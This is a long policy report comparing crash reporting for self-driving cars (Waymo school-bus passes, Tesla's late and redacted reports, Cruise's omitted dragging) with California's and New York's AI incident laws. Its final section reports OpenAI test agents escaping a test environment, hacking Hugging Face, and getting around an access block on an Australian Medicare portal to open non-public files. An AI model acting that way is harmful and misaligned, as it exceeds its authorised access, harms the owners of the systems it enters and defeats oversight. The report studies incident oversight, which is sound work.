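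In early December the district lent Waymo seven buses and a parking lot for four hours of tests with two Waymo vehicles. The district's transport director told School Transportation News that two or three more violations followed. The district had also asked Waymo to stop driving at the times when children were getting on and off buses, and Waymo refused.

Waymo said in January that its performance had improved materially since the update, but Austin's figures don't show this clearly. The district counted 19 passes from the start of classes to the end of November, or about 1.4 per school week. It counted five from 1 December to 12 January, or about 1.3 per school week if the winter holiday lasted two weeks. With so few events, the underlying rate could still have halved, and Waymo may have had more taxis on the road by then.

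The pass on 12 January had a different immediate cause from the one in the recall. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) gives a preliminary account in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). An empty Waymo was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. It sent a question to a remote worker in Michigan: "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker replied "No", and the taxi drove past the extended stop arms. Waymo's correction changed how the software weighed blocking a bus against staying put, so it could not prevent this mistake.

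An exceedance rule could easily have missed the mistake too. If it checked for passes only when the log recorded a school bus with active signals, the worker's answer might have made this pass look legal. A safer rule would flag every pass of a stationary school bus and have someone check the video.

Five other vehicles passed the same bus. Austin's cameras record a little over 7,000 illegal passes a year, so Waymo's 24 were a tiny share. But an assistant police chief told FOX 7 Austin that about 98 percent of people cited in the first semester did not receive a second citation. A fleet meets far more buses than one driver does, so comparing the two is unfair. The officer's point is still reasonable, since a company that has corrected a software fault should be able to stop it from recurring in every vehicle.

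In November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles because most of the incidents it had identified happened after the company said the fix was complete. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. If that is accurate, later changes may have worked, although the period includes the summer holidays, and police in most places don't review video from every school bus as they do in Austin.

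Most of the school-bus incidents NHTSA counted came after the November update, so the update did not end the problem, but it may still have reduced how often incidents happened. If there were 10 incidents in the two months before the update and 12 in the four months after it, most would have come after the update even though the monthly rate fell from 5 to 3. NHTSA asked Waymo for the number of school-bus encounters, which would allow a better comparison. But the agency's public summary withholds the total number of incidents as confidential, according to the news site Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026).

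### What a recall does across a fleet

When a carmaker recalls privately owned cars, it has to notify the owners, who may need to visit a dealer. Waymo owns its taxis and can update them all itself, so its recall filings have tended to describe work it had already done. It filed the school-bus recall 23 days after it finished the update, and the gate recall four and a half months after. The filing still makes the defect public and gives NHTSA a date to check later incidents against.

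A company can also limit where and when its vehicles drive while it works on the software. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo drove into a flooded section of a road with a 40-mile-per-hour limit. The same day, Waymo tightened its weather restrictions and changed its maps, according to Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue*. Four days later, it began a recall of 3,791 vehicles. Waymo was still developing the permanent remedy when NHTSA acknowledged the recall. Temporarily limiting the operational design domain is much faster than correcting the software. Austin's request that Waymo stay off the roads during school-bus hours would have been the same kind of limit.

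A software update changes a whole fleet within weeks, whereas airlines retrain pilots one by one, and a retrained pilot can forget. But an update can spread a fault just as quickly, while one pilot's bad habit does not spread to every cockpit at once. The August release spread the school-bus fault through Waymo's fleet, and in the recall report Waymo put the share of affected vehicles with the defect at 100 percent. Airlines can also watch a retrained pilot fly the manoeuvre again, whereas a developer has to predict how new software will handle thousands of slightly different street scenes. Waymo described its validation of the November update as successful, but the passes continued. The company still has to train its remote workers much as an airline trains its crews.

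### Red lights and school zones

In October 2025 NHTSA also opened an investigation into Tesla's driver-assistance system, Full Self-Driving, over possible traffic violations such as running red lights and driving in the wrong lane. The investigation was based on 58 incident reports, according to BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars*. The order doesn't cover violations that end without a crash, but an exceedance rule could use a car's position and the recorded colour of the signal to detect when it runs a red light.

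A petition filed on 23 September 2026 alleges that Tesla's robotaxis speed in active school zones. UA.News' *NHTSA considers petition over alleged Tesla robotaxi speeding near schools* reports that the petitioner cited three videos from social media. NHTSA counts four incidents, none involving a crash. The agency opened a review on 9 October to decide whether to investigate. Tesla does not disclose the size of its fleet, so the agency estimates that the petition covers about 1,000 vehicles.

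Three videos can show that speeding happened, but not how often. Tesla could probably calculate the rate from its own logs. It could use a simple rule to flag every time a robotaxi exceeded the school-zone limit while that limit was in force, then divide the total by the number of trips through active zones. The main difficulty would be keeping the map of zones and their hours accurate.

On 23 January 2026, a Waymo taxi in Santa Monica struck a child who had run into the road on her way to school. She had minor injuries and did not need to go to hospital, according to Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026). The crash was still reportable because the taxi hit a pedestrian. Six days after the crash, NHTSA opened an investigation into whether the taxi had been cautious enough for a school area at drop-off time.

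### Interference with first responders

Claims Journal's *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says* (2026) reports that NHTSA's head, Jonathan Morrison, wrote to the industry on 8 July 2026 about a "clear pattern" of driverless vehicles interfering with police, firefighters and ambulances. Vehicles had driven into active emergency scenes, blocked the paths of emergency crews and failed to respond to flares, smoke and traffic cones. Morrison called this a "functional insufficiency", a shortcoming in what a system can do even when no part of it has broken.

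NHTSA named neither the companies nor the incidents, so outsiders can't trace this problem from its first event to a remedy. In one case, local media reported that a Waymo in Dallas partially blocked the route of fire trucks heading to a burning apartment building in late May. If the taxi hit nothing, the federal order required no report, however long it delayed the trucks. California's new immobilisation reports cover only some cases of this kind, and only within the state.

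The letter called for a quick solution and promised meetings with developers by the end of the month. Unlike a recall, it did not specify a defect, the affected vehicles or a deadline for fixing them, which makes it hard to test whether the problem has gone away. Companies could at least count how often their vehicles stopped in front of an approaching emergency vehicle or crossed a line of cones.

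### Comparing the ways NHTSA found out

NHTSA opened the school-bus case 25 days after the Atlanta pass, but opened the gate-collision case 17 months after the first collision. One video of a taxi driving past children is alarming on its own, whereas one damaged gate means little until there are several, so the difference in speed doesn't show that television is a better source than crash reports. The crash order also covers the whole country, while the number of known school-bus passes depends on where the cameras are. A district without cameras could have as many passes as Austin and hardly know about them.

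| Source | What it revealed | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory crash reports | Collisions with gates and chains | Anything without an impact |
| Waymo's own monitoring | A rise in school-bus passes | Events that the vehicle or a remote worker misread |
| School-bus cameras | Passes in Austin, including those after the fix | Other kinds of violation, and districts without cameras |
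| News reports and videos | The Atlanta pass and the blocked fire trucks in Dallas | Events that nobody filmed or reported |
| Petition | Alleged speeding in school zones | How often the problem happens |

In its renewal request, NHTSA called the order "a primary source" of information about potential defects in automated driving, with good reason. But the agency has no comparable routine source for dangerous driving that ends without a crash. Passing a stopped school bus, speeding in a school zone and running a red light would be fairly easy to define as exceedances, and Waymo was already tracking the first.

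A duty to report such counts might have brought the school-bus problem to NHTSA a few weeks earlier. It would have helped more after the update, when monthly figures for passes per thousand school-bus encounters could have given the agency an early indication of whether the update was working, while Austin was still sending Waymo citations. Instead, NHTSA opened its recall query almost a year after Waymo finished installing the update.

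## Where has the reporting been inconsistent, late or withheld?

Crash reporting for automated vehicles has gone wrong in four ways. Companies have filled in the same form differently because its definitions could be read in more than one way. Some carmakers receive far more data from their cars than other carmakers do, so they know about more crashes. Companies can keep the most informative parts of a report confidential, and Tesla has done so for nearly all its reports on driver assistance. In October 2023, the robotaxi company Cruise told regulators about a crash but left out that its car had dragged a pedestrian.

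### Unequal knowledge of crashes

Better data collection can raise a company's reported crash count. NHTSA cautions that a company may have more reports "simply because they are aware of more incidents".

Suppose two makers' cars each drive a billion miles a year with a Level 2 system on. Maker A's cars have 500 reportable crashes, and telemetry alerts the company to 95 percent of them. Maker B's cars have 1,000, and telemetry alerts the company to 20 percent. A files 475 reports and B files 200, so A has more than twice as many reports even though its cars crash half as often. Publishing the mileage would not correct this, because the error is in the number of crashes. If B improved its telemetry to match A's, its reports would rise nearly fivefold although its cars were no more dangerous. This gives a company that wants a low count a reason not to collect the data.

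The reports also differ in content. A car can transmit that an air bag went off, but only a person can report neck pain that developed that evening. NHTSA tells users not to assume that the reports are statistically representative of all crashes.

Tesla files about 85 percent of all Level 2 reports, covering nearly 4,000 crashes, according to *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data* (Lambert, 2026), an investigation for the news site Electrek. Lambert believes Tesla's cars drive more miles with driver assistance than any other maker's. High mileage and good telemetry could together produce most of Tesla's share of the reports, but nobody outside the companies can tell how much each contributes.

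Changes over time are just as hard to interpret. Artvoice's *Tesla Autopilot Hits A Record 207 Crashes In A Single Month* reports that May 2026 had the most Tesla crashes of any month. But drivers were using the systems for more miles by then, and Tesla says it had also repaired a fault in its crash data collection, which could raise the count even without more crashes.

### Tesla's late reports

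In August 2025, NHTSA opened an audit query, which examines whether a company has followed the rules, after noticing Tesla reports of crashes that had happened several months or more earlier, as Shepardson (2025) reported in *US probing delays in Tesla crash reports involving driver assistance systems*. Tesla had been required to report most of those crashes within one or five days of receiving notice of them, according to the agency's opening document (NHTSA, 2025). It had filed many of the reports in a single batch and others one after another. Tesla blamed a problem with its data collection, which it said it had fixed.

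NHTSA sent Tesla *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025) on 25 September, with a list of 123 reports that might have been late. It asked when Tesla had first received notice of each crash, which systems had failed, and whether any reports were still missing.

The reporting deadline runs from the date of notice. Suppose a car transmits crash data on 1 March, a faulty database search misses it, an employee finds it on 1 September, and Tesla reports the crash on 5 September. The report is about six months late if Tesla had notice in March, but on time if notice began only when a person saw the data. March is the more natural reading, because telemetry counts as notice under the order and a company could otherwise postpone its deadlines by not looking at its own data.

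The batch of reports fits Tesla's explanation, since repairing a broken search would probably turn up a backlog all at once. But a broken search would not explain everything NHTSA asked about. The agency had received allegations that owners told Tesla about crashes it may never have reported. Its September letter asked Tesla to list every reportable crash it had learned of through consumer claims but had not reported.

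NHTSA dropped that demand in a revised letter on 10 October and instead asked how Tesla handles complaints and lawsuits that its telemetry does not confirm. It also asked why Tesla had not reported a crash that killed four people, which Tesla blamed on a drunk driver, according to the headline of a news article the letter cites. Disagreeing with an allegation does not excuse a company from reporting it. The new questions were probably easier for Tesla to answer, but a description of a process gives investigators less to check than a list of crashes would.

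If all 123 reports were late and NHTSA treated them as one related series of violations, Tesla's fines could reach the legal maximum of about $139 million after 41 days. Tesla's answers were due on 21 November 2025. Artvoice described the inquiry as still open in mid-2026, and NHTSA does not appear to have announced a finding or a penalty since. Tesla's explanation remains plausible but unconfirmed.

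### Jang's study of the federal files

Reports that are complete and on time can still be hard to combine. In the November 2026 preprint comparing crashes of automated and human-driven vehicles, Jang found several places where companies' reporting habits, rather than how their vehicles drove, could produce a misleading result.

The study breaks down each group's total by type of crash. This doesn't require mileage data, so the study can include every company that files reports on automated driving systems. Jang started with all the filings up to August 2026 and narrowed them down.

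| Step | Number left |
|---|---|
| All filings | 3,773 |
| Latest version of each report | 3,336 |
| System confirmed on, public road | 3,031 |
| One entry per incident | 2,668 |
| After excluding incidents on the basis of their narratives | 2,450 |
| Incidents from 2021–2024 | 828 |

Counting every filing would have overstated the number of relevant crashes by more than half. The last step was necessary because the comparison data, NHTSA's national sample of police-reported crashes, ended in 2024.

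Jang used a large language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to assign each narrative to one of the crash types in the national sample. To exclude minor contacts, Jang applied two filters. One kept crashes with an injury, a tow or an air bag deployment. For the other, Jang asked the model whether a reasonable person would have called the police. Jang claimed a difference only if it appeared under both filters.

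Two types of crash made up a smaller share of driverless vehicles' crashes than of human drivers' crashes. For crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path, typically a left turn in front of oncoming traffic, the driverless share was between 0.23 and 0.46 times the human share. For single-vehicle crashes, it was between 0.19 and 0.56 times. For example, if 10 percent of human drivers' crashes were of the turning kind, between 2.3 and 4.6 percent of driverless crashes would be.

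A type of crash can make up a smaller share of the total without happening less often. If other drivers often ran into the back of robotaxis, for example, the share of every other type would shrink. In its own research, Waymo found lower rates of intersection and single-vehicle crashes per mile, so a real difference is more likely, at least for Waymo.

Among the more serious rear-end crashes, the automated vehicle hit another vehicle about 12 times for every 100 times another vehicle hit it. For human drivers the two numbers are equal. Jang notes that abrupt braking could make this ratio look better than it should by causing other drivers to hit the automated vehicle more often.

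The study has one author, and its main findings depend on a language model's classification of text. Jang checked the model's output against form fields that were not given to the model, and the two matched on crash type 74 percent of the time. The model correctly labeled all 59 single-vehicle crashes that the fields could identify, but it also mislabeled some other crashes as single-vehicle. Correcting this overcount would widen the difference from human drivers.

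The turning result is less certain because no field identifies those crashes directly. The difference would disappear only if the model missed more than half of them. But when Jang counted every crash involving a left turn or a U-turn, and weighted the human data to resemble the conditions in which automated vehicles drive, the share was higher for automated vehicles than for human drivers. That count includes many crashes of other types, so it neither refutes the finding nor confirms it independently of the model.

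### Four traps in the same data

The form asks what type of driver or operator the vehicle had, and companies have answered differently for cars with nobody at the wheel. Waymo answers "None", while Cruise answered "Remote (Commercial / Test)". Selecting only "None" gives 456 crashes from 2021–2024, 455 of them Waymo's. Adding the remote category brings in 120 more, all from other companies, but these may include crashes in which a person was steering remotely, which are of little use for judging the software.

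Tesla's reports have made the "Remote" category harder to use. Walford (2026), in *Autonomous & Self Driving Vehicle News*, describes a Houston crash in which a remote worker drove a Tesla robotaxi up a grassy slope and into a tree stump at 2 miles per hour. It was the first crash that Tesla coded as remote, although remote workers had been driving in two earlier ones. Those two cars also had a safety monitor on board, which may have given Tesla a reason to code them differently. Still, a search for "Remote" would return the Houston crash and ordinary driverless trips by Cruise, but miss the two earlier Tesla crashes.

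Researchers often use towing as a sign of a serious crash. Only the automated vehicle was towed in 791 of the 2,450 incidents, compared with 159 in which the other party's vehicle was towed. Damage alone probably doesn't explain the difference, because the automated vehicle was often stationary. Companies also tow a robotaxi when a knock has disabled a sensor and it can't continue by itself.

The choice of which tows to count can reverse a result. When Jang counted crashes in which any vehicle was towed, sideswipes between vehicles travelling in the same direction made up 2.2 times as large a share of automated-vehicle crashes as of human-driver crashes. When only a tow of the other vehicle counted, their share was about a third of the human one. With the same change, crashes while reversing went from ten times the human share to none.

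The form has no question about whether anyone was in the car. Jang instead used a question about seat belts, which companies answered with "No Passenger In Vehicle" for 52 percent of driverless crashes. Among the more serious crashes, someone was injured in 14 percent of those with an empty robotaxi, 44 percent of those with an occupied one and 66 percent of human-driver crashes. Comparing only occupied trips with human driving introduces a smaller bias of its own, because occupied trips may take different roads at different times.

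Companies often leave facts out of the narrative that they entered elsewhere on the form. The table shows how often the model classified a crash as too minor to report because the narrative did not mention the relevant fact.

| Fact recorded elsewhere on the form | Crashes | Narrative silent, crash judged minor |
|---|---|---|
| Injury | 241 | 18 (7.5%) |
| Air bag deployment | 112 | 20 (17.9%) |
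| Police agency | 512 | 237 (46.3%) |

This figure is a minimum, because the model could have reached the right judgement for another reason even when the narrative omitted the facts. The companies disclosed the same facts in nearby fields, so the omissions are not evidence of concealment. But anyone who relies on the narratives alone will count too few serious crashes.

The wording of the narratives also influences readers. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact showed that the automated vehicle had hit the other one. Working from the narratives, the model identified the automated vehicle as the one that hit the other in only 7 of these crashes, although it was instructed to ignore fault and consider only the contact. Jang therefore used the recorded points of contact to determine which vehicle had hit the other.

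### One model of car in two files

NHTSA publishes one file for crashes involving automated driving systems, another for Level 2 systems, and a third for crashes in which the company did not specify the type of system. It says that companies sometimes chose the wrong type under earlier versions of the order and that it is working with them to correct the data.

Tesla's purpose-built robotaxi, the Cybercab, is an example of a model that can be in both files. Its commercial service began in Austin on 3 September 2026 with cars that have no steering wheel or pedals, according to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026). By mid-November it had been in eight reported crashes, according to *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026). AutoGuide's *NHTSA Reports 8 Tesla Cybercab Crashes, Including One At High Speed* breaks them down.

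| | Automated driving system file | Level 2 file |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes | 4 | 4 |
| Operation | Robotaxi service, one with a safety monitor | Prototypes with a steering wheel and a test driver |
| Places | Austin | Austin, Philadelphia, Tampa and Lehi, Utah |
| Speed before the crash | 5 mph or less | 0 to 53 mph |
| Crashes with a known injury | 0 | 2 |
| Narratives | Public | Redacted |

AutoGuide produced the article with AI and had staff edit it, so its breakdown is provisional until someone checks it against the federal files. If the breakdown is correct, a search for the Cybercab in only the automated driving systems file will turn up four scrapes but not the collision at 53 miles per hour.

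There is a reasonable case for the split, because a crash with a human supervising is different evidence about the software from a crash without one. But not all companies apply it the same way. Under SAE's definitions, the level depends on what the maker designed the system to do, so a robotaxi remains Level 4 even with a test driver. Of Jang's 828 crashes in the file for automated driving systems, 252 do not count as driverless under either definition, and most of those probably happened during tests with a driver. Tesla could reply that its prototypes run software designed for human supervision.

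The order requires companies to report fewer kinds of crash at Level 2 than at higher levels of automation, so a company that classifies its road tests as Level 2 has fewer crashes to report, and the public sees fewer of them.

Tesla's robotaxis, most of them Model Ys, had 14 reported crashes by February 2026, according to CBS News' *Tesla robotaxis involved in 14 crashes since launching in Austin, Texas*. AutoGuide puts the number of reports at 22 in July and 43 in November. The service expanded to more cities over that period, so the increase alone does not show that the driving got worse.

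### Redacted narratives

By Lambert's count, Tesla has withheld the narrative in 99.9 percent of its Level 2 reports every year, while General Motors, Ford, Honda and Toyota withhold almost no narratives. Tesla also withholds the software version in nearly all of its reports, so outsiders can't tell crashes on Autopilot from crashes on Full Self-Driving.

Lambert works around this by matching the remaining fields with news stories. A Tesla report still gives the city, month, vehicle, speed and time of the crash, and local police usually give the same details for fatal crashes. The method identifies individual crashes but is biased towards those that made the news, and it can't recover the software version.

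The other large carmakers evidently accept the risk that thousands of narratives with version numbers would show competitors which faults they had fixed and when. Tesla could cite that risk to defend its secrecy, but it has since given up some of that secrecy itself. The narratives of its robotaxi crashes became public in May 2026, as Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* describes, but its Level 2 narratives were still hidden in September.

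The robotaxi narratives immediately showed that remote workers had been driving in two earlier crashes. In July 2025 a safety monitor asked for help, and a remote worker took over, sped up, mounted the curb and hit a metal fence. In January 2026 another remote worker drove into a construction barricade at about 9 miles per hour. Without the narratives, outsiders might have blamed the software for both crashes.

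Walford summarises a later narrative in which a Tesla in Dallas turned into a parking entrance and hit a metal chain. Waymo had recalled its software over the same kind of collision. One crash doesn't establish a pattern, but outsiders can now watch for similar ones.

Readable narratives also make it easier for outsiders to question a company's claims. Tesla's claim of no injuries in 3.11 million driverless miles covers January to mid-October 2026 and excludes trips with a safety monitor, according to AutoGuide. In September, a Tesla robotaxi in Dallas drove over a pothole at about 29 miles per hour, and one of its two riders alleged that they had sought medical care, according to a report reproduced in The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash*. Tesla's claim could still be accurate if a monitor was on board or if the company does not count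 unverified injuries.

### Cruise and the pedestrian

On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing the street, and the impact threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car braked but still hit her, then stopped. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the car pulled over towards the kerb, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

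When Cruise staff met regulators the day after the crash, they knew the car had dragged a person. But neither the company's one-day report to NHTSA nor its ten-day update mentioned the dragging. This was the most important fact for finding a defect, because many drivers could not have avoided the first impact, but almost anyone would have kept the car stopped with a person under it. Cruise later recalled 950 vehicles to change how they respond after a collision.

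The California DMV said that Cruise had shown it video that ended when the car first stopped, and that it learned about the dragging from another government agency. Cruise maintained that it had played the full video. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise hired to investigate, concluded in January 2024 that staff had relied on the video to show what happened, that a poor internet connection had disrupted it, and that staff had not pointed out the dragging. The firm did not find that they had intended to deceive regulators. But Cruise later admitted, in an agreement with federal prosecutors, that it had filed a false report to influence a federal investigation.

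| Authority | Date | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| California DMV | October 2023 | Suspension of driverless permits |
| California Public Utilities Commission | June 2024 | $112,500 penalty |
| NHTSA | September 2024 | $1.5 million penalty and at least two years of extra reporting |
| Department of Justice | November 2024 | $500,000 criminal fine and a deferred prosecution agreement |

The penalties total about $2.1 million, a small sum for a company that General Motors had funded with billions. Losing the permits did far more damage, because it ended Cruise's driverless service in San Francisco. Cruise soon halted its operations nationwide, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024. NHTSA's settlement also required Cruise to report its fleet size and mileage, which the standing order doesn't require.

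### Which remedy fits which cause?

A remedy that works for one of these causes may do nothing for another.

| Cause | Example | Suitable remedy | What would not help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vague definitions | "None" and "Remote" for the same kind of trip | Separate, precise questions on the form | Higher fines |
| Unequal data access | A carmaker that never hears of a crash | Minimum standards for recording and sending crash data | A longer form |
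| Commercial secrecy | Tesla's Level 2 narratives | A short public account that companies can't withhold | Better telemetry |
| Deliberate omission | The dragging in San Francisco | Original video and logs, with severe penalties | Clearer definitions |

Vague definitions are the easiest problem to fix. NHTSA could ask whether anyone was in the vehicle, whether anyone on board could drive it, whether a remote worker was driving or only giving advice, and whether a towed vehicle was towed because of damage or because of company policy. Companies already know the answers, so these four questions would add little to the two hours that NHTSA estimates a report takes. The agency could also require companies to classify test vehicles by the system's intended automation level.

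Unequal data access is harder to correct, because some cars have no means of sending data. A standard for new cars could require them to record whether driver assistance was on when an air bag deploys, and to send that record to the maker. The standard would take years to reach most cars on the road and would raise privacy questions. In the meantime, each maker could disclose what share of its cars can send crash data, so that readers would at least know to be cautious about comparisons like the one between makers A and B.

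Police and insurance records could reveal some of the missing crashes. They are especially useful because the order is, according to IIHS (2026), the only national crash-reporting requirement of its kind, so there is no second federal file to compare it with. But police may not know whether driver assistance was on, so a police record can show that a company left out a crash but not that the company had to report it.

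A deadline for the chief counsel's rulings on confidentiality claims would help reduce commercial secrecy. The agency could also split the narrative into a plain account of what the vehicles and people did, which would always be public, and a technical explanation, which a company could ask to protect. Some carmakers already publish their narratives, so the public part is feasible.

To detect deliberate omissions, a regulator needs the original evidence as well as the company's summary. If Cruise had been required to send the complete video and vehicle log with its first report, leaving a sentence out of the narrative would have achieved little. NHTSA could limit this requirement to crashes that involve a death, a hospital visit or a pedestrian, so that its staff would have time to watch the recordings. Airlines' protection from punishment excludes deliberate acts, so a confidential system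 for sharing fleet data need not protect a company that behaved as Cruise did.

The cause of Tesla's late reports isn't yet clear. If the data never reached the company, the remedy is better equipment. If the data arrived and nobody looked at it, NHTSA needs a clearer rule on when notice begins, and companies need to test their reporting systems, for example by checking each month that a sample of known air bag deployments was properly reported. If owners complained and Tesla decided not to file, penalties are the right response. NHTSA asked for the dates and records that would show which of these happened, and publishing its findings would let other companies correct the same fault.

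## Which parts of this could work for general-purpose AI?

Airline-style monitoring could work for AI agents if somebody has written down which systems they may use and what they may do in them. An agent is an AI system that acts through software, for example by opening web pages, running code or preparing payments, so other software can count each time it exceeds its limits. The method suits chatbots much less well because they answer questions on almost any subject, so they have no stated limits of this kind to exceed, and any harm usually happens where the developer can't see it. Crash reporting already has a counterpart in state law, but California's threshold is so high that it excluded a widely reported AI hack in July 2026.

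### State laws on AI incidents

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers frontier models, which are general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations.

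New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor signed the final version in March 2026, and a law firm's alert, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), notes that it brought the act closer to California's law. New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) defines a reportable event, called a critical safety incident, just as California does. It can be any of the following:

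- Someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it responds), changes them or takes them without permission, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk becomes real and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception during an evaluation designed to provoke it does not count.

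A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a single incident will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. Only the rule on deception can apply before anyone suffers harm.

| | Federal crash order | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Since June 2021 | Since 1 January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 |
| Trigger | A crash with the automation recently on that meets the order's criteria | A critical safety incident | A critical safety incident |
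| Deadline | 5 days from notice, or monthly for less serious crashes | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from a determination or a reasonable belief |
| Recipient | NHTSA | California's Office of Emergency Services | An office in New York's Department of Financial Services |
| Publication | Monthly, with up to three items withheld | No access through records requests; anonymised yearly summary for the legislature and governor from 2027 | No access through records requests; anonymised yearly summary for the governor and legislative leaders from 2028 |
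| Maximum penalty | $27,874 per violation per day, up to about $139 million | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Exposure data | None | None | None |

If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, both states also require the developer to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

The penalties are small compared with those for car makers. After 36 days, a company that withheld one crash report could owe more than California's maximum fine. Both states require all frontier developers to report, but they can fine only those with yearly revenue above $500 million for failing to do so.

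The two states' reporting deadlines also start at different points. California's 15 days run from when the developer discovers the incident. Under New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026), the 72 hours can start as soon as the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, which gives a company less room to delay reporting by continuing to investigate. Both states let developers amend a report later, so they don't need every fact before filing.

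CalMatters (2025), a Californian news site, says that even the lawmakers who receive California's incident reports may get them with trade secrets removed. The Legislature kept the reports from the public on the grounds that they could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. This argument is stronger for AI incidents than for car crashes. A report that explains how an agent broke into a server could help someone else break in, but a report that a taxi hit a chain doesn't help anyone cause another crash. The danger mostly ends once the server's owner has fixed the fault, so it justifies delaying publication more than keeping the report secret permanently.

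The high threshold is a more serious weakness. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* also criticises it, and says it is unclear what consequences the reports will have. NHTSA noticed that taxis were hitting gates because it also collects reports of minor crashes. Under a law that mostly covers deaths and injuries, regulators may receive no reports for years and then one about a disaster.

This fits poorly with the purpose of SB 53. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes the law as a way to generate evidence about AI risks for future policy. It concludes that California still needs to ensure that the government is told enough about serious incidents. But the yearly review that SB 53 requires covers only the definitions of frontier models and their developers, so nobody has to reconsider the definition of an incident.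 New York has more flexibility because its office must recommend any changes to the law in its yearly report and can consider additional reporting requirements by regulation.

The state forms must collect the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of a model. They don't have to collect the model's version or how much people were using it. This hardly matters at the current threshold, since 50 deaths are a problem however much the model is used. If a state lowered the threshold to collect milder events, it would need both facts to tell whether a model had more incidents because it was worse or because people used it more.

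### The agent in the Medicare portal

In July 2026, AI agents made by OpenAI broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that California said the hack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. OpenAI then reviewed its records for similar behaviour and found an earlier case in Australia.

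OpenAI had asked an agent to research public spending on medicine as part of an internal test. The agent lacked some of the safeguards in OpenAI's public models. It tried and failed to get non-public data from one Australian agency, then turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance. When the portal blocked access to certain information, the agent got around the restriction. It opened non-public files and wrote a small test file to the server. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records.

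Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the timeline from nearly 100 pages of emails and texts that the government gave to parliament.

| Date in Australia, 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent gets into the portal. | 0 |
| 12 August at the latest | OpenAI's security team records the incident. | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare. | 83 |
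| 11 September | Agency staff see the email. | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms that the portal has a vulnerability. | 88 |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the breach. | 92 |
| 24 September | The government announces it. | 97 |

OpenAI attributed its delay in reporting the breach to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Some checking was reasonable, because a false alarm would have wasted the agency's time. But the portal's owner could have helped check, and anyone else who found the same weakness could have used it in the meantime.

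Neither state law would have required a report. Nobody died or was injured, and the damage was far below $1 billion. The rule on deception covers a model that deceives its own developer, and this agent got around the controls of an outside organisation. New York's law was also not yet in force.

If the definitions had covered the breach, the deadlines below would have applied, assuming OpenAI discovered it on 12 August. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* gives the discovery date as 11 August, which would make most of the deadlines a day earlier.

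| Rule | Start of the clock | Report due |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, 15 days | Discovery on 12 August | 27 August |
| Federal crash order, 5 days | Notice on 12 August | 17 August |
| RAISE Act, 72 hours | Reasonable belief on 12 August | 15 August |
| Federal crash order, 5 days, if an unread log counts as notice | 19 June | 24 June |

OpenAI's email would have missed every one of these deadlines. The last row, like Tesla's late crash reports, raises the question of whether a company has notice of something in its data before anyone looks at it.

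Even a report filed on time would have gone to an emergency office in California or a financial regulator in New York. Both may pass reports to other parts of government, but neither law requires the developer to tell the organisation whose system the agent entered. The other driver in a car crash usually knows it happened. The Australian government was unaware of the breach, and its prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said the investigation would also examine why its own systems had not detected it, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

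Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the deputy prime minister called the impact "relatively minor". That makes the case a good test of reporting rules, because an airline would want to know about a flight that crossed a serious limit even if it landed safely. The breach showed that this agent would work around a refusal and that the portal had a weakness, with no known harm to patients.

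A simple remedy would be to make any unauthorised entry by an AI into another organisation's system reportable to that organisation and to a regulator, regardless of the damage. The regulator would need a rule to exclude trivial cases, such as an agent that follows a broken link to a page it shouldn't see. Such a rule is easier to write than a list of everything an AI might do wrong.

### What a developer would need to monitor its agents

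A reporting deadline could have shortened the 29 days between OpenAI's discovery and its email, but only routine monitoring could have shortened the 54 days before the discovery. Such monitoring needs the four features of flight data monitoring: continuous recording, agreed limits, a count of how much the system is used, and a way to correct problems.

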